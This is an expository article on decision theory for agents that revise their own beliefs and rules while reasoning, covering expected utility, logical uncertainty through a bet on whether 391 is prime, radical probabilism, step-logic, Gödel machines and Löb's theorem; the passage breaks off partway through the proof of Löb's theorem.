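# Decision theory for agents that rewrite their own knowledge while reasoning

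## What do standard models of a rational agent assume about its knowledge?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will bring about. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program, as long as it has preferences, beliefs and a set of options. The standard theory describes the agent at a single moment, when it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs and only has to choose.

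Reasoning rarely fits the standard models. A chess player may change her mind about a move while she thinks, even though the board hasn't changed. A program that searches for proofs adds theorems to its store as it works, and may also alter its own search procedure. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have studied agents that add to, withdraw or rewrite what they know, and sometimes the rules by which they reason and choose, before they have finished deciding what to do. Much of this work drops assumptions that the standard theory often leaves unstated.

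### A decision at one moment

A decision problem has acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the agent. States are the ways the world might be that lie outside its control. Each act, combined with each state, leads to an outcome. The agent attaches to every outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent does A:

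EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

The standard rule of choice is to take the act with the highest expected utility.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker has to decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it leaves the walker dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If the utilities were 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and unencumbered, the order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

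The figure of 0.6 is a prior, a probability that the agent holds before some piece of evidence arrives. When the evidence e does arrive, the standard theory has the agent revise its probability for a hypothesis h by conditioning, according to Bayes' law:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e).

Suppose, with the original utilities, that the walker can listen to a forecast that predicts dry weather on 80% of dry days and 30% of wet days. The chance of hearing "dry" is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. After hearing it, the walker lowers the probability of rain to 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36, and leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.4. After a forecast of rain, the walker raises the probability to 0.84, and the expected utility of leaving the umbrella is only 1.6.

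The walker could have decided the night before to take the umbrella if the forecast is rain and leave it if the forecast is dry. A plan like this, which maps each possible observation to an act, is called a policy. Its expected utility before the forecast is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6.4 = 5.7, compared with 5 for always carrying the umbrella. Here the walker would act the same way whether they picked a policy in advance or waited for the forecast and then picked an act. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe cases where the two methods lead to different choices because somebody else acts on a prediction of how the agent would respond.

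In the formula, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o "if the agent does A", but decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means. In evidential decision theory, P_A(o) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given that the agent does A. In causal decision theory, it is the probability of o when only the effects of A are taken into account and everything else is held fixed. The two theories agree about the umbrella, since carrying one neither causes rain nor is evidence of it. They differ when an act is evidence about something it does not cause, such as the behaviour of an exact copy of the agent.

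### What the model holds fixed

In all of this, the probabilities are set before the calculation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts the convention that acts and states are logically independent, so no state rules out any act. The table therefore cannot include a state such as "the walker is about to leave the umbrella behind", and the walker's deliberation cannot change the probabilities it uses. The agent may still learn, as the walker does from the forecast, but the prior already determines what it will believe after every possible observation. A model of a rational agent is static if it fixes the agent's beliefs and rule of choice before the agent decides.

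A stronger assumption is that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes, which is called logical omniscience. Many formal models build this in by treating a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Two provably equivalent sentences then stand for the same set, so the agent has to take the same attitude to both. Every theorem of logic stands for the set of all worlds, so the agent has to be certain of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* acknowledges that this requirement is very strict and that ordinary people do not meet it.

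A logically omniscient agent that knows the definition of π assigns probability 1 or 0 to the claim that the hundred-thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not done the calculation would more sensibly assign it a probability of one in ten. Uncertainty about the result of a computation or proof not yet carried out is called logical uncertainty, and the standard theory cannot represent it. Nor can conditioning model what an agent learns by calculating, because a calculation eliminates no possibility that the prior had left open. Oddly, a logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code should also already know what it is going to do, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*.

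Demski and Garrabrant build their survey around two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts with a prior over all computable environments, in which shorter programs get more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under that prior. AIXI itself is not computable, and the model requires the agent to be computationally more powerful than anything it reasons about.

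Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect. Demski and Garrabrant call her an embedded agent and list four features of such agents. She has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store even one exact description of it, which would have to include a full description of her. She can reason about and improve herself. She is also made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. Alexei can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging, so he may consider which facts are worth learning, but never whether to think differently. Emmy can consider both, because her decision process is part of the world she can act on.

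Demski and Garrabrant argue that embedded agents have to solve problems different in kind from the one AIXI solves, so even a good approximation to AIXI would leave those problems untouched. This seems right for self-revision. AIXI never alters its way of thinking, so approximating it more closely gives no guidance on which alterations to accept. It would be unfair to object to AIXI merely because nobody could run it. Physicists use frictionless planes, and Demski and Garrabrant themselves defend abstract models that are meant to explain a phenomenon rather than to be executed.

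### An agent whose state changes as it thinks

A more suitable description gives the agent a state at every step of its computation. The state contains a knowledge base K, made up of the statements, probabilities and rules that the agent reasons from at that step, and a set R, made up of its rules of inference and its rule of choice. One step of computation takes the pair (K, R) to a new pair (K′, R′), with or without a new observation. Any change the agent makes to its own K or R is a rewrite, and the resulting agent is its successor. The static model is the special case in which thinking changes neither K nor R.

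The mildest way for an agent to rewrite its knowledge is to derive a consequence of what it already believes. The walker believes that a falling barometer means rain and that the barometer has fallen. After a moment's thought, the walker concludes that it will rain, without any new information from outside. The standard model has no such step because it assumes a logically omniscient agent, which would have believed the conclusion from the start.

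Deduction alone never requires an agent to retract a belief, because deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that extra premises never remove a conclusion. Everyday reasoning constantly breaks this rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The walker withdraws the prediction of rain on learning that the barometer is broken, although the earlier statements about the needle's position are still true. Formal theories of belief revision describe such retractions, representing an agent by both its current beliefs and its dispositions to revise them. But they too require the set of beliefs to contain all its own consequences at every stage, so they model how new information changes an agent's beliefs but not the work of deducing consequences.

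An agent may also change a rule of inference. For example, a program that accepts only statements it has proved itself might later adopt the rule of accepting whatever a certain other program reports. The new rule changes which beliefs the agent can reach, even if it changes none of the agent's beliefs immediately, so a bad rule can do damage long after the agent adopts it.

Finally, the agent may replace its rule of choice. The walker who used to pick the best act after each forecast might instead choose a policy every Sunday and follow it all week, or stop maximising and accept any act that scores at least 4. This can change the walker's behaviour without changing the walker's utilities or beliefs about the weather.

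### When a rule of choice approves of itself

An agent needs a decision rule to decide whether to replace its decision rule, and the obvious candidate is the one it already has. A decision rule is reflectively consistent if it gives no reason to replace itself. We can test this by treating keeping the rule and switching to a particular alternative as two acts, then checking which one the current rule recommends.

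Soares and Fallenstein use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to show that causal decision theory fails. An agent will play against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Once the copy exists, the agent cannot causally affect the copy's choice. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Its copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1. But if the agent turns itself into a cooperator before it is copied, it causes the copy to be a cooperator too, and each gets 2. Under causal decision theory, the agent should therefore stop using the theory before it is copied.

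Decision theorists disagree about how much it counts against a theory if it recommends its own replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), expect the correct theory to endorse its own use. They give a theory that recommends its own replacement some credit for spotting its flaws, but they do not consider it a strong candidate for the standard of rational choice. A defender of causal decision theory can agree that an agent should sometimes replace the theory, yet deny that this makes the theory wrong, because some situations reward irrational dispositions and a sound theory should recognize them. Nor does endorsing its own use show that a theory is good. A rule that always prefers to leave things as they are would never recommend its own replacement, but it would also keep an agent from making useful changes.

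Reflective consistency concerns only an agent's decision rule. Demski's *Understanding Trust* considers more broadly which properties persist in an agent that can modify itself. A property tiles if it passes from an agent to its successor because the agent does not want to remove it.

### How a sentence or a program can refer to itself

An agent that reasons about its own rules has to represent those rules inside its own reasoning. Two theorems of mathematical logic, both based on the same technique, show that it can do so without harmful circularity, even though a full description of the agent would have to contain itself.

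The diagonal lemma is about sentences in a formal theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Each formula gets a code number, so that facts about formulas become facts about numbers. Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, bases the proof on substitution, which means mechanically replacing the variable x in a formula with a number. The number can be the code of the formula itself.

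Now pick any property A that the theory can express, and proceed as follows.

1. Form the formula B(x): "the sentence that results from putting the number x into the formula with code x has property A."
2. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a code number. Call it k.
3. Put k into B(x). The result is a sentence, B(k), which we may call D.
4. Unpack D. It is true exactly when the sentence that results from putting k into the formula with code k has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives D.

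So D is true exactly when D has property A, and the theory can prove this equivalence. D is a fixed point, meaning a value, sentence or program that a given transformation turns into an equivalent one. If A is the property of having no proof in the theory, D amounts to "this sentence has no proof", which Gödel used to prove his first incompleteness theorem. The lemma is also used to prove Löb's theorem, which limits what an agent can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

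For programs, the corresponding result is the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. He stated and proved it in two lines of a short note, according to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010). Here is a toy version in English: Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who takes "this" to mean the quoted words and follows the instruction will write out the instruction itself. The unquoted half is a procedure that uses the quoted half as data.

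Kleene's theorem turns this into a general tool. Suppose all programs are numbered, and let f(x, y) be any computation that takes a program number x and another input y. Then there is a program n that gives the same result as f(n, y) on every input y. In other words, a program can include the line "obtain my own code" and then do anything computable with that code. To construct n, we first write a program e with two inputs, t and y. It computes the number of the program obtained by fixing the first input of program t at t, then runs f on that number and y. We then fix the first input of e at e's own number and call the resulting program n. Running n on y means running e on e and y, which computes the number n and then runs f on n and y. As in the diagonal lemma, the construction works by giving an object its own number.

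Another form of the theorem applies directly to rewriting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves that any mechanical procedure that turns every program into some program, perhaps to improve it, leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged. The procedure may change that program's text, but the new text computes the same function. The program need not be useful. If the procedure alters each program so that it adds 1 to whatever number it would have produced, the only programs that behave the same afterwards are those that never produce a number.

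## What goes wrong when an agent's knowledge changes while it is still reasoning?

The static model can fail without any self-reference. Suppose an agent can buy a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if 391 is prime. The agent knows what a prime number is and how to divide, but it has not divided yet. If it cares only about money, it should buy the ticket whenever its credence, the probability it assigns to 391 being prime, is above 0.5.

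### A bet that changes with the arithmetic

Near a large number n, about one whole number in every ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 391 this gives 1/5.97, or about 0.17. The estimate is good, since 17 of the 101 numbers from 341 to 441 are prime. At this credence the ticket is worth 17 cents, so the agent should decline it.

Then the agent starts dividing. Half the numbers in this range are even and none of those is prime, so when 2 fails to divide 391, the agent's credence that 391 is prime doubles to 0.34. In general, when a prime p fails to divide the number, the agent multiplies its credence by p/(p − 1). Its credence rises to just over 0.50 after 3 fails, to 0.63 after 5 fails, and to 0.87 after 7, 11 and 13 fail. The agent then tries 17 and finds that 17 × 23 = 391.

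| Primes tried so far | Credence that 391 is prime | Expected profit on the ticket | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.17 | −33 cents | decline |
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.63 | +13 cents | buy |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 0.87 | +37 cents | buy |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 | 0 | −50 cents | decline |

The better choice flips twice, although the agent has observed nothing new. What it should do depends on when it has to stop.

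### Why conditioning does not describe this

Each multiplication correctly applies Bayes' law to a number picked at random from near 391, because learning that 2 does not divide such a number is evidence that it is prime. But 391 is a specific number, and in the standard model it is prime in no possible world. The prior probability that it is prime is therefore already 0, and learning that 2 does not divide it cannot change that.

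The agent might pretend that 391 came from a random draw, but it would then have to choose which numbers to draw from. Three of the eleven numbers from 341 to 441 that end in 1, as 391 does, are prime, so drawing from those gives a starting credence of 0.27 instead of 0.17. The pretence also gives the wrong credence at the end of the calculation. Suppose 17 and 19 had also failed to divide 391. Any composite number below 400 has a prime factor below 20, so the agent would have proved that 391 is prime. Yet the multiplications would have raised its credence only to 0.98, a figure that no coherent prior yields.

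Another repair is to add impossible worlds to the prior, including some in which 391 is prime. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem this causes with a bet on whether the digit of π in position 10^100 is odd. The natural credence is 0.5 for each answer. One of the answers is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. The bet therefore seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $1 billion, or $500 million, which is absurd. To avoid this, the agent must not draw every consequence of the possibilities it considers. Which impossible worlds it can consider then depends on how far it has reasoned, even though fixing the prior in advance was supposed to make that irrelevant.

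A defender of conditioning can say that the result of a calculation is an observation like any other. The agent reads "23" off a calculator's screen and conditions on having read it. This is the best of the three repairs, and it accurately describes someone who consults a trusted calculator. But it doesn't remove the difficulty, because the agent still needs a probability for each reading under each arithmetical hypothesis. These probabilities have to respect all the logical relations between the hypotheses, and working them out is another large computation.

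### A bookmaker who has finished the sum

Betting arguments are the usual reason given for obeying the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. If someone's credences for rain and for no rain add up to 1.1, a bookmaker can sell that person two tickets for $1.10 in total, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the buyer loses 10 cents either way.

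"Whatever happens" here means in every possible world, and 391 is composite in all of them. An agent that has tried the primes up to 13 and buys the 50-cent ticket has therefore accepted a Dutch book consisting of a single bet. Only a credence of 0 from the start would have kept it safe. By this argument, a careful estimate of 0.87 is as irrational as a wild guess of 0.99. But the bookmaker's only advantage is having divided by 17, and we wouldn't call a bettor irrational for losing to someone who already knew the result of the race.

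A second betting argument is supposed to show that an agent must revise its beliefs by conditioning. Suppose the walker thinks a forecast of dry weather has probability 0.5, and that rain has probability 0.36 given that forecast, but plans to raise the probability of rain to 0.5 after hearing it. Before the forecast, the walker sells a bookmaker a ticket for 36 cents that pays $1 if it rains. The sale is void unless the forecast is dry. They also make an even bet of 7 cents, which the walker wins if the forecast is dry. If the forecast is dry, the walker now values the ticket at 50 cents and buys it back at that price, losing 14 cents on the ticket and winning 7 on the bet. If the forecast is rain, the sale is void and the walker loses the bet, so the walker loses 7 cents in either case.

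The trick works because the bookmaker knew beforehand that the walker would move to 0.5. Demski argues that this proves less than its users suppose. It shows only that an agent that knows how it will revise its beliefs should do so by something like conditioning. An agent whose credence about 391 is 0.63 does not know what that credence will be after three more divisions. It could find out by doing the divisions, but by then it would already have revised its beliefs.

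Under a weaker constraint that still holds, an agent's present credence should equal the probability-weighted average of the credences it might have next. When the agent's credence is 0.63, its next step is to test whether the number is divisible by 7. One in seven of the numbers that have passed the earlier tests is a multiple of 7, so the agent expects its credence to fall to 0 with probability 1/7 and rise to 0.73 with probability 6/7, which averages to 0.63. If the agent expected its credence to rise on average, a bookmaker could use only the agent's own beliefs to buy tickets from it now and expect to sell them back at a higher price. Research on logical induction preserves more of the betting argument by limiting how much the bookmaker can compute.

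### The price of calculation

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes through thought alone, as when a chess player looks further ahead in a position that is already fully visible. He also proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that deliberation takes. On this view, the agent must decide whether to keep dividing as well as whether to buy.

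We can calculate what the remaining divisions are worth in the 391 case. At a credence of 0.17, the agent would otherwise decline the ticket. Knowing the answer would gain it 50 cents in the 17% of cases where the number is prime, so the answer is worth about 8 cents. At 0.63, the agent would otherwise buy, and the answer is worth about 19 cents because it would save the agent a 50-cent loss 37% of the time. At 0.87, the same reasoning gives about 6 cents. If trying 17 and 19 cost more than that, the agent should stop and buy a ticket that is in fact worthless. Calculation is worth most when the choice is close. These sums were easy because the density of primes is well known. In general, an agent would have to calculate what calculating is worth, and Good's proposal has no rule for where that regress should end.

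*Slightly more realistic personal probability*, by the philosopher Ian Hacking (2012; first published in 1967), takes up the same problem, starting from a difficulty raised by the statistician L. J. Savage. To comply fully with the theory, someone risking money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking therefore ties certainty to what a person knows instead of what is logically true. People can know one statement and know that it implies another, yet not know the other because they have not yet put the two together. An agent could have the product 17 × 23 = 391 stored in a multiplication table and still give 391 some chance of being prime until it connects the table with the ticket. This fits real reasoners much better, but it is very permissive, since an agent that never puts anything together would also comply.

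In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman requires an agent's probabilities to be coherent only within a limited stock of sentences and the inferences the agent can carry out among them. If the stock contains "391 is prime" and some statements about small divisors, but no derivation that leads to 17 × 23, the agent can assign "391 is prime" a credence of 0.87 without being incoherent. Probabilities are relative to this context of sentences and inferences, and can shift when it changes.

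Randomised primality tests, which Gaifman also draws on, show how easy it is to misread such numbers. In the test devised by the computer scientist Michael Rabin, a composite number has a probability of at most 1/4 of passing each round. That probability comes from the random choices made during the test. The probability that a number is composite given that it has passed is different, because it also depends on the agent's prior credence. So even with the best tests, the agent still needs a starting credence about a fact of arithmetic, and coherence within a small stock of sentences does not determine one.

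### Radical probabilism

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected the idea that all learning is conditioning, for reasons unrelated to computation. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he calls himself a Bayesian but admits that he is not one by the definitions of several other writers, including Hacking.

Demski has revived what Jeffrey called radical probabilism because it suits agents that change their minds by thinking. Radical probabilism rejects the "dogmatic" view that every rational change of belief is conditioning on an observation. The dogmatic view assumes that only observation changes beliefs, that whatever an agent learns becomes certain, and that when the agent learns A, its probabilities conditional on A stay the same, which is called rigidity. Radical probabilism requires none of these assumptions.

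If the agent gives up certainty but keeps rigidity, it gets a rule now known as Jeffrey conditioning. When some experience moves the probability of A to c, the new probability of any other claim B is

P_new(B) = c · P(B | A) + (1 − c) · P(B | not A).

If the walker hears the forecast through a wall and is 80% sure it was for dry weather, the probability of rain becomes 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.456, between the two values that a clearly heard forecast would give. An agent can weight its probabilities in the same way when a rule of thumb makes it fairly confident, without proof, that a number is prime.

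Giving up rigidity as well allows what Demski calls fluid updates, which permit almost any change except raising a probability from 0. For example, someone might not be able to say in advance what they would believe about related questions after seeing a convincing proof of a surprising theorem, because they would have to think it over.

Engineers raise the obvious objection that a program needs some procedure for changing its beliefs, that anyone who has the procedure can predict the changes, and that a bookmaker can exploit predictable changes unless they are rigid. Demski replies that knowing a procedure is different from knowing its output. The agent with the ticket knows that it will divide 391 by successive primes, but it can't predict what its credence will become, because the only way to find out is to do the division.

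Some constraints remain, and Demski argues that one of them is stricter than any that conditioning imposes. Suppose an agent's credence in some claim never stops swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back. A bookmaker can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true from the agent for 40 cents when the credence is low, sell it back for 60 cents when it is high, and repeat this forever. So a rational agent's credence must eventually settle, although a single rise and fall, as with 391, is harmless.

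Conditioning does not guarantee that an agent's probabilities will settle. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and starts with probability 1/2 on each. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time they are, the agent's probability for each hypothesis returns to 1/2, and the next toss moves it to 1/3 or 2/3, so it never settles.

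This agent gave a fair coin no chance at all. Adding a fair coin to its hypotheses would fix that case, but not the case of a coin that lands in runs of 5 heads, 25 tails, 125 heads and so on. If that pattern is added too, critics will probably find another. Demski leaves open whether some general prior always converges. His stronger point is that an embedded agent can never have the true description of its world among its hypotheses. Even so, requiring credences to converge doesn't help much with a single ticket, because an agent could hold any credence about 391 for the first million steps and still converge.

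### A logic with a clock

The probabilistic responses describe an agent whose estimates improve. Agents also jump to conclusions and have to retract them, sometimes while still reasoning from them. Classical logic handles this badly, because a single contradiction lets the agent derive every sentence in its language. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, call this the swamping problem. They object to studying a reasoner by its "final tray", the set of everything it could ever conclude. An agent that has to act needs to know what it currently believes, and there may never be a final set.

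Their alternative, step-logic, divides reasoning into numbered steps. At each step, the agent applies every rule once to its beliefs from the previous step. Their most developed version uses the following rules.

- The agent looks at a clock. At step 5 it gains the belief Now(5), meaning "the time is 5".
- Any observation made at a step becomes a belief at that step.
- If the agent believes A and "if A then B", it believes B at the next step. A variant of this rule handles general statements.
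- If a sentence occurs as part of one of the agent's beliefs at step i, but the agent does not believe that sentence itself, then at step i + 1 it believes "I did not believe this at step i".
- If the agent believes both A and not-A at step i, then at step i + 1 it records a belief of the form Contra(i, A, not-A).
- All other beliefs carry over to the next step, except beliefs about the current time and the two members of a contradiction that the agent has just recorded.

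The agent must drop Now(5) at step 6 because it is then false. The agent's knowledge of its own ignorance also lags by a step. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis explain that it must, because an agent that added "I do not believe A" to the set of beliefs the sentence describes would be changing that set while describing it. The agent would also have infinitely many such sentences to add, since there are infinitely many sentences it does not believe.

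Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis illustrate the rules with a person who reasons, "I don't know that I have a brother, so I must not have one." We can give the same formulas a meaning in the 391 case. Let F be "391 has a factor other than 1 and itself". The agent starts with three beliefs:

- M: 17 × 23 = 391.
- M → F: if 17 × 23 = 391, then 391 has such a factor.
- D: for any time x, if it is now x and I did not believe F at x − 1, then F is false.

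D is a default, a rule for assuming a conclusion when the agent knows of no reason against it. It is a crude rule, the kind an agent might use if it expected to notice factors quickly.

| Step | What is new, apart from the clock | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, M → F, D | observation |
| 2 | F; "I did not believe F at step 1" | M with M → F; looking back at step 1 |
| 3 | not-F | D with Now(2) and "I did not believe F at step 1" |
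| 4 | Contra(3, F, not-F) | F and not-F were both present at step 3 |
| 5 | F again; not-F has gone | neither carries over, but M with M → F gives F afresh |

At step 3 the agent believes both that 391 has a factor (F) and that it has none (not-F). Nothing else follows from this contradiction, because the agent has no rule for deriving arbitrary sentences from one. The agent notices the contradiction at step 4 and stops carrying either belief forward at step 5. F returns because the agent still has good reasons for it. The default can't bring back not-F, because it applies only if the agent didn't believe F one step earlier, and by now it did.

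The agent ends up with the right belief here only because of the timing and the exact wording of D. Suppose it had instead stored "if it is now x, then, if I did not believe F at x − 1, F is false", which is equivalent in classical logic. At step 3 the agent would then conclude "if I did not believe F at step 1, F is false". This sentence doesn't mention the current time, so it carries over to later steps, and it remains true that the agent did not believe F at step 1. The agent would therefore derive not-F again at every later step, however often it recorded the contradiction. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis found this fault themselves and had no general solution.

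The rules also do not trace a contradiction to its source. If F and not-F both followed from ordinary stored beliefs, blocking the pair would achieve nothing, since the agent would derive both again. If the agent never derived both explicitly, it could keep reasoning from inconsistent beliefs indefinitely. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis prove that the logic stays consistent at every step if the agent's observations are all logically valid and do not mention the current time, but these conditions exclude nearly every case of interest. They conjecture, but do not prove, that some powerful and natural class of step-logics always recovers from a finite number of bad inputs. They also question whether an agent should always try to resolve a contradiction. For example, someone who has to rescue a person tied to a railway line may do better to set the contradiction aside and keep moving.

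Step-logic grew into a family of systems called active logics. These keep a history of past reasoning separate from current beliefs, so an agent can reject a conclusion and still remember having drawn it (*Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, University of Maryland). Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues worked out what such an agent's beliefs could mean when they are inconsistent (*Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, 2008). Their agent's knowledge base is finite at each time t and can change through inference, observation or forgetting.

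Anderson and colleagues build on the idea that an inconsistent set of beliefs can seem consistent to someone who has not examined it closely. In their example, Fred believes that John is from the midwest, that John is happy, and that John is unhappy if he is from the midwest. They represent Fred's view by treating one occurrence of "John is happy" as a different sentence, which makes the set consistent. Under their definition of soundness, every classically sound rule remains sound when its premises are consistent, but a contradiction no longer entails everything. Their result covers a single agent in a world that does not change, using a language too simple to express a theorem such as Fermat's.

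These logics describe changes to a knowledge base in more detail than the probabilistic accounts do, and they treat retraction as a normal part of reasoning, but they have no rule for choosing what to do. At step 3 the agent believes both F and not-F, and if the ticket seller wants an answer then, the agent has no credence to multiply by a dollar. The logics also don't account for what the agent gives up by reasoning for another step. Even eventual consistency is only conjectured in general, so later beliefs aren't guaranteed to be more accurate than earlier ones.

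### The process or the single decision

Demski and John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agency, disagreed about what a theory of such agents should explain first. Demski wants to start with the process by which an agent learns and changes. The static approach assumes a decision problem and a set of probabilities without explaining how the agent came by either, and it leaves no room for learning how to act. An agent that is not logically omniscient can't be expected to get any particular decision right, since it may not yet have done the relevant reasoning, or may not have learned to act on the result. It can still be expected to improve over time, as long as nothing destroys it first, so on this view rationality is a property of how the agent revises itself.

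Wentworth agrees that a full theory will need all this, but thinks theorists should begin with an agent that takes in some data, thinks, and acts once. His best argument is that people knew cats pursue goals, and worked out a good deal about what cats want and can learn, long before anyone understood how cats evolved. A theory of agents should also cover things like cats, which live for a limited time and never converge to optimal behaviour. Without an account of what an effective agent looks like at a given time, we would hardly know which processes to study.

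Demski answers that cats do not get everything right on the first try either. He adds that researchers have worked on the static approach for much longer, so easier discoveries are more likely to lie elsewhere, and that attempts to treat logical uncertainty statically have gone poorly.

The ticket example partly supports each of them. Of the numbers from 341 to 441, twenty have no prime factor up to 13, and seventeen of those are prime. An agent that paid 50 cents for a ticket on each of the twenty would make $7 overall, and 391 would be one of its three losses. This is a good reason to call the purchase at 0.87 rational, and, as Demski would expect, it concerns a procedure applied to many numbers. But an agent offered one ticket, with time for six divisions, has to answer before any long run begins. Demski acknowledges that theories about the limit of learning have this weakness, and has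 sometimes described a bounded agent's single decision as the harder problem, to be left for later.

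## Can an agent prove that its rewritten self will act well?

An agent that is wrong about 391 loses 50 cents, and its next division may correct the mistake. A bad change to the agent's rules can last much longer, because the rewritten agent uses the new rules to decide whether to change them back. A very cautious agent would therefore rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

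### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that follows this policy. The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for rewrites. Its initial software contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The axioms describe what each hardware instruction does to the machine's memory, which inputs count as rewards, how the environment may respond, and the utility function. They also describe the initial software itself, which they can do without circularity because a program can obtain its own code, as in Kleene's recursion theorem.

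The proof searcher runs small programs that write proofs. Each program builds a proof line by line and also writes a candidate rewrite into a reserved part of memory. It can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of memory contains at a stated time, so it cannot produce an invalid proof. Recording memory lets the machine get a program's output by running the program, which is sometimes faster than deducing it. But the reading procedure stores its own working data in memory, so the machine must not record any part that the reading would change.

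The machine rewrites itself when a proof ends with a statement of the form

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

where u is expected utility and t is slightly in the future, to leave time for checking. Schmidhuber calls such a statement a target theorem. "Not switching" means carrying on with the present software, which would keep searching for other rewrites. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite worth 5 but would soon find one worth 8 if it waited. Waiting is then worth nearly 8, so the target theorem for the rewrite worth 5 is false. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this: any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one.

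This is a narrower kind of optimality than the name suggests. It compares a rewrite only with what the present searcher would go on to find, and a machine that never proves a target theorem keeps its poor initial software. The theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true to guarantee a good result. A consistent set of axioms might state that a lever delivers a reward when it actually delivers a shock, and the machine could then prove that it should rewrite itself to press the lever.

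The search can be extremely slow. In each round, the searcher gives every small program time in proportion to its prior probability, which falls with its length. The total time doubles each round. If a program with probability P would find a proof in f steps, the searcher needs f/P steps, to within a small factor. For a program of ten instructions chosen from a set of 16, P is 1/16^10, so the search takes about a trillion times as long as running that program alone. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because this slowdown factor stays the same however hard the problem is. He expects the machine to reduce such delays by rewriting its own searcher. For instance, he suggests that the machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

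Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove is useful. He thinks this should not worry us, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But people constantly argue that a conclusion is true because a reliable method of proof produced it, and the machine cannot use that argument.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and let □φ abbreviate "T proves φ". Anyone who relies on T presumably accepts that if T proves a sentence φ, then φ is true, which we write as □φ → φ. Logicians call this a reflection principle for T. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T can prove □φ → φ only for those sentences φ that T already proves.

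The proof uses the diagonal lemma and three facts about provability:

- If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because T can check the proof.
- T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
- T proves □φ → □□φ, which amounts to knowing that proofs can be checked.

Now suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → φ. In English, L is "if this sentence is provable, then φ".
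2. T proves that L implies □L → φ. By the first two facts, T also proves that □L implies □□L → □φ.
3. By the third fact, □L implies □□L. So T proves □L → □φ.
4. T proves □φ → φ by assumption, so T proves □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. Since T proves L, it proves □L. Together with step 4, this gives a proof of φ.

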